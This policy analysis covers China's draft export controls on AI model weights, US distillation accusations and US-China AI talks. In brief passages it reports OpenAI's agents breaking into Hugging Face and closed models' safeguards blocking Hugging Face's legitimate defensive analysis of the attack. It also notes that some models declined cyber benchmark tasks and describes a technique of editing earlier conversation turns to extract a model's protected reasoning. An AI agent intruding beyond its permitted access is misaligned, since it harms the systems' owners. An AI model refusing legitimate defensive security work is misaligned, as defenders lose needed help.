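Most of the announcement is a draft. The ministries proposed 40 new Catalogue entries: 23 on AI, 12 on solar power and five on biomedicine. The draft would ban the export of 14 of these technologies and require a licence for the other 26. Six of the AI entries are bans and 17 are restrictions, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The public could comment until 15 November. IT之家 reported that the ministries asked for views on the thresholds and the easier procedures as well as the list, so the provisions that protect open release could also change.

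No final Catalogue seems to have appeared by early December. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer posted on 3 December, still treats the new entries as a proposal.

The duty to register exports, on the other hand, began on 16 October and lasts until the revised Catalogue takes effect. Anyone who exports a listed technology must first register on a commerce ministry website, even if the export had already begun. etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) gives the four situations in which a company has to register:

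- It transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
- It licenses technology held in China for use abroad.
- The technology's owner or controller changes to a foreign one.
- The ministry specifically asks for registration in some other situation.

The list does not mention open-sourcing, but publication arguably falls under the second item because an open licence gives people abroad permission to use the weights. The registration form has a space for exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing, according to ChinaTalk. The rest of the form suits a sale better. It has fields for the recipient, the destination and the expected price, which a developer cannot usefully fill in for a free file on Hugging Face.

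Registration lets the ministry learn what companies are exporting and guard against possible risks, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal. It is not a licence, and each exporter judges for itself whether its technology is on the list. The duty to register covers all 40 technologies, including the 14 that the ministries want to ban, so for now a company could in theory register one of those and export it. Registering would warn officials in advance, though, and they have other ways to stop the export.

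ITHome quoted an account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and completed open releases by 22 October. DeepSeek's release may have been the update to V4.1-Flash's weights that vLLM dates to 17 October, the day after the announcement. The two cases show that registration can be quick and that at least some developers register before an open release. Slower cases may have gone unreported, because the state broadcaster had a reason to publicise cases that went smoothly, and a company that officials had told to wait would probably keep quiet.

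### Which models would need a licence?

The most important entry for open release restricts the core technology of large models. This includes the weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, the design of the model, and methods for training and running it efficiently. The entry applies to any model that meets at least one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it.
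- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten.

No Chinese model is close to the computing threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about a fifth of that, or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Biden administration used the same threshold in a 2023 executive order, and California uses it in its AI law, SB 53. Even GPT-5 would fall below it if Epoch's very tentative estimate is right.

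Mixture-of-experts models reach this threshold especially slowly. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each active parameter. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, so we can work out how much text a model like it would have to read:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

That is more than four times the 36 trillion tokens on which Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max.

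The parameter test covers such models much sooner because it counts all their parameters. In October ChinaTalk listed three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Qwen3.8-Max, which it listed twice, once under the name of its downloadable version. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max have since joined them. DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Meituan and Z.ai already had models near or above 1 trillion, and ChinaTalk expects their next ones to exceed 2 trillion. But a developer could avoid meeting the test by keeping its model just under 2 trillion.

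The ranking test is much vaguer. The ministries would rely on public evaluations by major Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms. A model could qualify through its overall performance, a specialised ability, the number of requests it receives worldwide, its safety, the efficiency of its training, or another measure. With ten places for each, the five named measures alone give up to 50 places, and there could be more if each specialised ability has its own top ten. The draft doesn't name an official ranking, and existing rankings often differ.

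A cheap and popular model might therefore need a licence even if it isn't especially capable. For example, heavy use on OpenRouter could have put Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash on such a list in January 2026. The ranking test may explain why DeepSeek and MiniMax registered, since neither had a model above 2 trillion parameters in October and no Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP. But they may have registered because of another AI entry, or just to be safe.

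Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), another law firm's analysis, says a model is judged by its rank at the time of export. DeepSeek published V4.1-Flash's weights before outsiders had much chance to rank the model, whereas Moonshot waited twelve days to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's, which gave ranking sites time to test it. The ranking test could therefore cover a developer that allowed time for outside testing but miss one that published at once. The ministry could prevent this by using the developer's own test results, but the developer would have a stake in those results.

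The draft could still cover a small, unranked model if its developer trained it on sensitive data. It would ban the export of models offered as services if they were trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in China's data rules, and restrict their export if they were trained on "important data", the class below. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that these limits could apply to the weights even if the training data never leaves China.

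The restriction on important data has two exceptions. The first covers data that anyone can lawfully obtain in public. The second covers models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, as long as the data doesn't substantially improve research in a sensitive field, the developer takes security measures, and the model doesn't reproduce the data. Under the second exception, a model trained on 36 trillion tokens could include up to 36 billion tokens of important data. Both exceptions apply only to the important-data entry, so a model with 2.4 trillion parameters would still need a licence under another entry.

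### The two provisions that protect open release

The ministries would exclude AI technology from the rules if it has already entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or other means. "Public domain" here seems to mean publicly available, not unowned. Akin reads the exclusion as applying to every AI entry, including those that ban exports.

A developer could get an automatic licence to open-source restricted technology that is not yet public. The commerce ministry described the procedure in a Q&A that 凤凰网 published on the day of the announcement, and promised that companies could "basically" export as soon as they filed. The same procedure would cover several other activities, such as running a model in a company's own data centre abroad or doing joint research with foreign resources.

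The ministry also explained how the rules would treat other ways of offering a model abroad, based on whether restricted technology leaves China. The table shows the result for a large model in the restricted category.

| How the developer offers the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
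| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence required, automatic procedure available |
| As weights for one foreign customer to run | Licence required, normally through the ordinary procedure |
| As weights for anyone to download | Licence required, automatic procedure available |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

Under the draft rules, a developer that wanted to sell its weights to a bank in Jakarta could face a full review, while one that released the same weights publicly could get permission automatically. This difference suggests that the ministry wants to support open source and isn't only trying to keep weights out of foreign hands. Its main worry is probably private transfers, in which the buyer may also get source code, training methods or technical help.

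The exclusion for lightweight versions could become a loophole. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that the ministry has not defined "lightweight" in detail and warn companies not to rely on the label alone. A version compressed to run on a phone seems to qualify, but it is less clear whether officials would accept a 2.4-trillion-parameter model compressed to fit on an expensive workstation.

### Kimi K3's published weights

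Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so Moonshot would need a licence to publish it for the first time under the new rules. But Moonshot published the weights in July, so the exclusion covers them. People could keep downloading them, and Moonshot would not have to remove anything.

The exclusion covers only what Moonshot published. If the company kept K3's training code and intermediate checkpoints private, it might still need a licence to share them with a foreign partner. An improved version of K3 would also have new, unpublished weights. Moonshot could argue that most of the technology in that version was already public, but the ministry could answer that the improvements are what it wants to control.

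The exclusion protects whatever is public when the final rules take effect. ChinaTalk pointed out in October that this gives developers a reason to publish before then. The draft is meant to give the state more control over future releases, but it could lead developers to make some of them sooner.

### A new model with 2.4 trillion parameters

A new model of this size would meet the parameter test, so its developer would need a licence to publish it. If none of the bans applied to the model, the developer could use the automatic procedure. Until the final Catalogue takes effect, the developer would only have to register.

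Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 4 November, while the comment period was still open. Under the reading of the draft that DeepSeek and MiniMax seem to have followed, Moonshot would have had to register first. Whether or not it did, the draft did not stop it from releasing a model well above the threshold.

The rules then in force also did not require Alibaba to keep Qwen4-Max closed twelve days later. Alibaba could have registered and published the model's weights despite its 2.4 trillion parameters. Officials may have privately asked the company not to, or it may have worried about the ban on malicious-code technology.

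### A 1.9-trillion-parameter model in the top ten

This model is below the parameter threshold and, like every other Chinese model so far, presumably below the computing threshold, but its rank would still put it in the restricted category. The developer could then publish it with an automatic licence, as it could if the model had 2.4 trillion parameters.

If the same model ranked eleventh on every list, the developer wouldn't need a licence under this entry. For an open release, ranking tenth instead of eleventh only affects whether the company has to file. The ranking matters much more for a private sale to a foreign customer, because the company with the tenth-ranked model would normally need an ordinary licence.

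Companies classify their own technology, so each developer would have to decide which rankings count. A cautious developer would probably file whenever its model was near the top of any well-known ranking. These filings would give the ministry a record of most important Chinese releases, including models well below 2 trillion parameters.

### A general model that is good at writing malicious code

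The ban on malicious-code technology matters most for security. As Akin summarises it, the entry covers AI-driven technology that generates malicious code, adapts to evade defences and automatically produces variants that escape detection. The technology must also meet performance thresholds and be able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The automatic procedure would not apply to it because it would be banned rather than restricted.

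The description clearly covers a program that uses AI to write a computer virus and then rewrites the virus until antivirus software misses it. It less clearly covers a language model that can do the same on request but that people mostly use for ordinary programming.

The ban would probably not cover most general models. The ministries wrote separate, restricted entries for the weights of large models and for AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities. Jincheng Tongda & Neal contrast the vulnerability entry with the ban and suggest that technology useful for both defence and attack may only need a licence. They also think it could matter whether a system is specifically or mainly intended for sensitive targets. On this reading, a developer could use an automatic licence to publish a model like GLM-5.3, which is very good at finding vulnerabilities.

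But the entry also refers to what the technology can do, and marketing a general model as a programming assistant doesn't make it less capable of attacking a power grid. It could also meet the test for a restricted model and still be banned under another entry. If officials decided that the weights themselves were malicious-code technology, the developer could not publish them at all.

The draft rules' effect on open release may depend on what "already public" means. If it means a particular set of weights, officials could ban a new model even if it were no better at hacking than Kimi K3. If it means the underlying ability, a developer could argue that K3 had already made that ability public, and the ban would apply only to models with abilities that people can't already download.

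A developer that removes hacking material from its training data, as Moonshot and Tencent say they have done, can argue more convincingly that the ban doesn't apply to its model. Uncertainty about whether the ban applies may therefore change how developers train models, even if the ministry never refuses anyone. It could also discourage a company from running or publishing thorough tests of its model's hacking ability, because a high score would be evidence that the ban applies.

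### Could officials refuse an automatic licence?

In trade policy, an automatic licence is usually one that officials grant for every proper application. The commerce ministry's promise of near-immediate export suggests that it means something similar. Global Times reports that these exports could proceed "upon registration".

Even so, the developer would have to apply. Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) likewise notes that approval is still necessary under a parallel provision for drug research. The ministry has not published all the details of the procedure, such as how long officials may take, what evidence they may request, or whether a company could appeal.

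Officials would also have to decide whether an application qualifies for an automatic licence. A release under the MIT licence clearly would. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 restricts large commercial hosts, so it isn't open source by a strict definition. Chinese officials use the term loosely and would probably accept it, but the final rules could give them a reason not to. They could also decide that a model falls under the malicious-code ban, which would rule out the automatic procedure without a formal refusal.

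An official who didn't want to refuse an application could delay it instead, by asking for more documents or not responding. As with the data-transfer reviews that Schaefer described, a long enough delay would have much the same effect as a refusal. The reported experience of DeepSeek and MiniMax is evidence against such delays, but they were registering under the interim system, which doesn't require approval in the same sense.

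The ministry could gain the power to refuse routinely by taking open-sourcing off the list of activities that qualify for automatic licences, without new thresholds or a new filing system. It has already said that it will keep adjusting the Catalogue.

### What if a developer published without a licence?

The draft rules would not technically prevent anyone from uploading model weights. Hugging Face has no duty to check for a Chinese export licence, and uploads don't go through customs. An employee with access to the weights could publish them in a few hours.

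After a release, the state could punish the company or the people responsible. For example, it could suspend Moonshot's hosted services, which would hurt Moonshot far more than losing one open release. But it could not recall the weights, just as it could not recall those of Kimi K3.

The exclusion for public technology might even help other Chinese companies export a model after an illegal release. They could argue that the weights, once online, had entered the public domain and that sending them abroad no longer required a licence. The ministry would surely object that an illegal release shouldn't remove its controls, and it could say so in the final rules. But people outside China could download the model either way, so the argument would make little practical difference to them.

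The requirement would therefore work mainly as a deterrent. It should work well on a company like Alibaba or Moonshot, which has offices, executives and a large business in China, but much less well on a thief or an employee about to leave the country.

### A record, a shield for Chinese technology, or a safety measure?

The draft may be a first step towards real control over open releases. According to ChinaTalk, the ministry had never before combined proposed Catalogue entries with an interim registration system. ChinaTalk interprets the registration system as a way to collect data before deciding what to license. If developers get used to filing before each release, officials will know who is about to publish what and could intervene beforehand. The ministry could later add a safety test or a waiting period to the filing process.

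That is a reason to watch the filing system, but it isn't evidence that Beijing plans to use it this way. The ministry's stated reason, to understand demand for technology exports, is plausible for controls this new. It also says it consulted leading companies before publishing the draft, and companies that publish their models would have had good reason to ask for the automatic procedure.

Protecting Chinese technology explains more of the list. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary, notes that China is among the world leaders in most of the listed technologies, and compares them to family assets that the country now wants to protect. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say the aims include keeping core technology from leaving the country and protecting national security. The AI entries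 also cover chip design and methods for connecting more than 10,000 accelerators, which are valuable to competitors but of little use to criminals.

Beijing set a precedent in July 2025, when it added battery-making technologies to the Catalogue. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation with a short introduction, interprets the addition as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in these technologies.

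Two details of the new draft support this reading. First, the ministry promises to remove technologies from the Catalogue when they are no longer advanced. This makes sense if the aim is to protect a lead, but less so if it is to prevent harm, because an outdated tool for attacking hospitals can still do a lot of damage. Second, safety is one of the measures in the ranking test, so a model could need a licence because it is one of the ten safest in the world, which would not make sense if the only aim were to keep dangerous models from spreading.

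The automatic licence for open-sourcing seems to conflict with the draft's purpose, because it would let a company give away the weights that the ministry supposedly wants to protect. HK01 argues that there is no conflict, because Beijing wants to stop buyers from taking away whole technology platforms while leaving normal exchange alone. The duty to register a change to foreign ownership fits this explanation well, since it would cover a sale like that of Manus.

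The case for reading the draft rules as a safety measure rests mostly on the bans. The ministry's spokesperson gave a clear security reason for controlling malicious-code technology, and the biomedical entries would ban the export of methods for making pathogens more dangerous. A government might reasonably want to keep both abilities from everyone, whether or not China leads in them. If the ministry used the malicious-code entry to block the open release of a general model, that would be the clearest evidence yet that Beijing is willing to restrict such releases on security grounds. There is no public sign that it has done so.

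The draft would do very little to make most large models safer. A developer could get an automatic licence without testing its model for dangerous abilities, filtering its training data or waiting for an outside review. The American order that used the same computing threshold required developers to report their safety tests to the government, whereas the Chinese draft uses the threshold to decide who needs permission to export.

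The bans on malicious code and dangerous pathogens look like safety measures. The entry on large models looks more like protection for Chinese technology, and its exception for open source leaves the state mainly with a record of releases. The officials who drafted the list may not have seen a need to choose between these aims, since Xi Jinping linked the protection of intellectual property to national security in a 2020 speech that ChinaTalk quotes.

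The draft rules would control exports, so they would not restrict development inside China. A company could train a model above all three thresholds without applying for an export licence. If the model were only in the restricted category, the company could also sell access to it worldwide through an API.

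## Would Chinese limits matter if developers elsewhere keep publishing?

China's export rules apply only to companies in China. If Beijing went further than its October draft and banned its developers from publishing weights at all, companies in France and the United States could keep publishing theirs. The strongest open-weight models are currently Chinese, so a ban would set back the best openly available model, but probably by only a few months.

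### The strongest open models from other countries

In October 2026 the French company Mistral launched Large 4 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. Artificial Analysis ranked it the best model outside the United States and China. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* compares it with Chinese models on version 4.3.2 of Artificial Analysis's general index. The table also includes the firm's cyber index scores where available.

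| Model | Country | Total parameters | General index | Cyber index | Cost per index task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | China | 1 trillion | 46 | 56 | $0.13 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 753 billion | 45 | — | $2.01 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 2.8 trillion | 44 | — | $2.00 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | China | 320 billion | 42 | 50 | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | China | 552 billion | 39 | — | $0.27 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | France | 1.05 trillion | 38 | 50 | $1.13 |

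Kimi K3 beat Large 4 by 6 points, even though Moonshot had published it almost three months earlier. Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro, so the gap has probably grown.

American companies publish weights too. Meta has released Muse Glimmer, OpenAI has released gpt-oss, and Nvidia and Amazon also have open models. None of these is in the table, but in Raschka's December comparison, Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind the best closed models and Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind.

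We can use these lags to estimate roughly what a Chinese ban would do. Suppose Beijing banned all open-weight releases on 1 January 2027. K3.1 Pro would still be available, but the best released model would stop improving. Around the end of March, an American or European developer might release a model as good, and progress would resume. From then on, the best released model would trail closed models by about six months instead of three. Officials would have about three more months to act after a closed model first showed a dangerous ability.

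The pause could be shorter, because American companies already have much stronger closed models and could publish better weights whenever they chose. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States needed more open models to counter China, according to América TeVé's *Estrategia global de seguridad de IA depende de cooperación EEUU-China*. But some Western developers may be publishing mainly to compete with Chinese companies, and they might publish less without that competition.

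A Chinese ban would probably do less to limit hacking ability. Large 4 is level with GLM-5.3-Flash on the cyber index and 6 points behind MiMo-V2.6-Pro. It scored 82% on CyberGym-E2E-AA, one of the index's three tests. Mistral calls that the highest score of any model, but the comparison is weakened because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 declined some of the tasks and scored 0% and 1%. Still, the result suggests that an attacker who could no longer get new Chinese models would soon have a reasonable substitute.

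### Accusations of distillation

American officials have mostly attacked Chinese open models over how developers made them. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science office, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale. Bessent then said it was possible to impose sanctions or add companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, took the two statements as a coordinated signal that Washington would act.

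In September three American security agencies issued a joint warning about "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies. OpenAI also said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

It is unclear how much distillation contributes to Chinese models' abilities. American officials call it the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. According to etnet's *路透：中美曾討論「蒸餾」AI模型問題，北京鼓勵此舉以降成本* (2026), people familiar with Chinese development told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. His view deserves some weight because OpenAI would benefit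 from blaming distillation.

China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied to the sanctions threat on 27 July, the day Moonshot uploaded K3's weights. It accused Washington of "artificial intelligence hegemonism" and argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after leading American ones to have been distilled from them. This argument is weak because a developer could have distilled an earlier American model. The ministry also pointed out that nearly 200 American startups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

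After the September warning, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) called distillation a normal technique and accused the United States of double standards, because American companies had distilled Chinese models. The two cases differ somewhat, because the MIT licence permits distillation, while Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their models in China. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to hold back Chinese AI companies, but offered to discuss AI's risks in talks between the two governments.

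Chinese officials were more accommodating in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, American commerce officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators, who said they would act if it infringed intellectual property but made no specific commitment. According to etnet, Chinese developers later asked regulators how to distinguish normal use of a foreign model from organised harvesting of its outputs.

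### What Washington has actually done

Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, by mid-October, the United States had not banned Chinese models or put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Companies had done more to stop distillation directly. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a technique that had helped some of them extract the model's reasoning.

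The clearest restriction on use came later that month, when the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and services from their computer systems and stop buying them. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the order cited supply-chain and data-security risks. The order doesn't apply to private companies, and Microsoft has offered DeepSeek's R1 to its cloud customers.

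In November Washington put an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore and six other companies in Southeast Asia on the Entity List because of the risk that they would divert restricted chips, as Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* explains. Alibaba denies that the subsidiary diverted any. Neither the listing nor the new rule on renting chips abroad restricts what Alibaba may publish, though both could make its next model harder to train.

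A broader ban on Chinese models would also hurt American companies that use them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. It then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines to examine more than 17,000 recorded events, and said the work took hours instead of days. Uren uses this case to argue against a ban, but he also expects both governments to restrict powerful open models before long.

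### Does American pressure make a Chinese limit more likely?

US pressure is likely to keep Beijing committed to open release. Washington has little control over public weights, so the more it shuts Chinese companies out of foreign markets, the more useful free weights become for reaching customers there.

Open release also wins China allies abroad. The startups the ministry cited in July were American companies lobbying their own government for Chinese products. Japan also has a stake. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, which was partly government-funded and was Japan's largest model when it launched in March, is built on DeepSeek V3. If Beijing stopped the releases, it would lose some of this support and seem to confirm American warnings about relying on Chinese technology.

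But pressure could also lead Beijing to use access to its models as leverage. China already does this with rare earths, and the proposed export rules would bring the models under the same system. The Newswire article similarly suggests that the new World AI Cooperation Organization could ration access to Chinese models as well as spread it. China's standards body has also begun drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models, which could give officials another way to intervene.

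If Washington banned Chinese models, Beijing would have less to lose by withholding them from Americans. But Beijing could not withhold public weights from one country alone. It would have to stop publication entirely and license the weights privately to friendly governments and companies, which might pass them on.

So far the pressure seems to have done more to protect open release than to threaten it. In September the commerce ministry defended open source in its case against Washington, and five weeks later it proposed automatic licences for open releases. The draft rules were an obvious opportunity to retaliate by withholding weights, and the ministry did not take it. That could change if the United States put Moonshot or Alibaba itself on the Entity List, because the ministry has promised to respond to any serious harm to Chinese interests.

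Beijing would probably treat a limit imposed in retaliation as something to trade away. If Washington eased its chip controls, Beijing could allow publication again, whether or not the models had become safer. Governments that want lasting limits on dangerous models should therefore be wary of welcoming a Chinese restriction that began in a trade dispute.

### Could states agree not to publish?

The US and Chinese governments each have reason to worry that their own limits would mostly help the other country. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* argues that restricting open releases by American developers would push users towards Chinese models without slowing China. Chinese officials could make the same argument about limits on Chinese developers. If both countries stopped publishing at once, neither would lose users to the other, so an agreement might be easier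 to accept than a one-sided limit.

An agreement on publication would be unusually easy to monitor. A developer that publishes weights wants people to find them, so neither government would need inspectors in the other's data centres to notice a release. A limit on development would be much harder to check, because a large data centre looks about the same from outside whether it is training a banned model or serving customers. Private transfers would be even harder to check, since one person can carry K3 on a single drive.

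Anyone can also study the published files. Kristy Loke, a research fellow who studies Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) that this makes open weights a promising subject for cooperation between countries that don't trust each other. Researchers in the United States and China can test the same model without relying on its developer's word. The files may also reveal a model's origin. People who read Rakuten AI 3.0's configuration files discovered that it came from DeepSeek V3, though a developer that wanted to hide the connection could have edited the files.

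Detecting a breach would still not undo it, because people would already have copies. An agreement would therefore have to deter breaches, for instance by allowing the other side to resume its own releases or impose trade penalties.

It might also be unclear who broke the agreement. If an anonymous account posted a model on BitTorrent, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, the developer's government could claim the model was stolen. Investigators could probably identify the model but might never prove who uploaded it.

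The terms of the agreement would affect how easy it was to enforce. Anyone can examine a model's files to check whether it has more than 2 trillion parameters. Checking whether it can write dangerous attack code takes testing, and the British and American institutes needed about a week for a preliminary assessment of K3. The two governments party to the agreement might dispute the results, especially if each suspected the other of using safety standards to hold back rival companies, a danger that Loke and Casper also raise.

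A rule requiring notice might be the simplest to check. Each government could tell the other about a planned release a month in advance and give the other's testers access to the model. If weights appeared without notice, both governments would know immediately, without testing the model, that someone had broken the rule. Notice alone wouldn't prevent a dangerous release, but it would give both governments time to object while the developer still had the only copy.

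An agreement between the United States and China would not bind France. If American and Chinese companies stopped publishing model weights, the French developer Mistral could have the best released model as soon as it passed K3.1 Pro. For a limit to last, every country with a developer near that level would have to join, and each additional country would make the agreement harder to negotiate.

### Has the US-China dialogue taken up open weights?

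There is no public sign that it has. American media reported that Trump and Xi's May summit in Beijing was due to cover the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups, but Loke and Casper note that neither government confirmed this. In July both countries joined the 19 other APEC economies in a statement backing open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). That phrase doesn't commit anyone to restricting a release.

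The US and China held their first official AI dialogue in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. The countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to meet again in November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), which announced the results, mentions AI's risks and benefits but not open weights.

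Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists hacking, biological weapons and AI agents that escape human control among the shared concerns. Open-weight models could contribute to all three, so they might come up in the talks even if nobody put them on the agenda.

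After the meeting, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this commitment. The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

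Gilad Abiri argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, that an incident channel only helps after something has gone wrong. He wants the US and Chinese governments to use their AI dialogue to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. This matters especially for open weights, because nobody can recall them after an incident.

Loke and Casper propose starting with a technical working group that would meet regularly, consult leading developers and share safety practices. It could later develop common standards for high-risk open models, and perhaps limits on the abilities any model may have. They don't propose a treaty at this stage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, so a working group may be about as much as the two governments would accept. The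 group could at least agree on how to test models before publication, and the governments would need that agreement before they could enforce any limit based on dangerous abilities.
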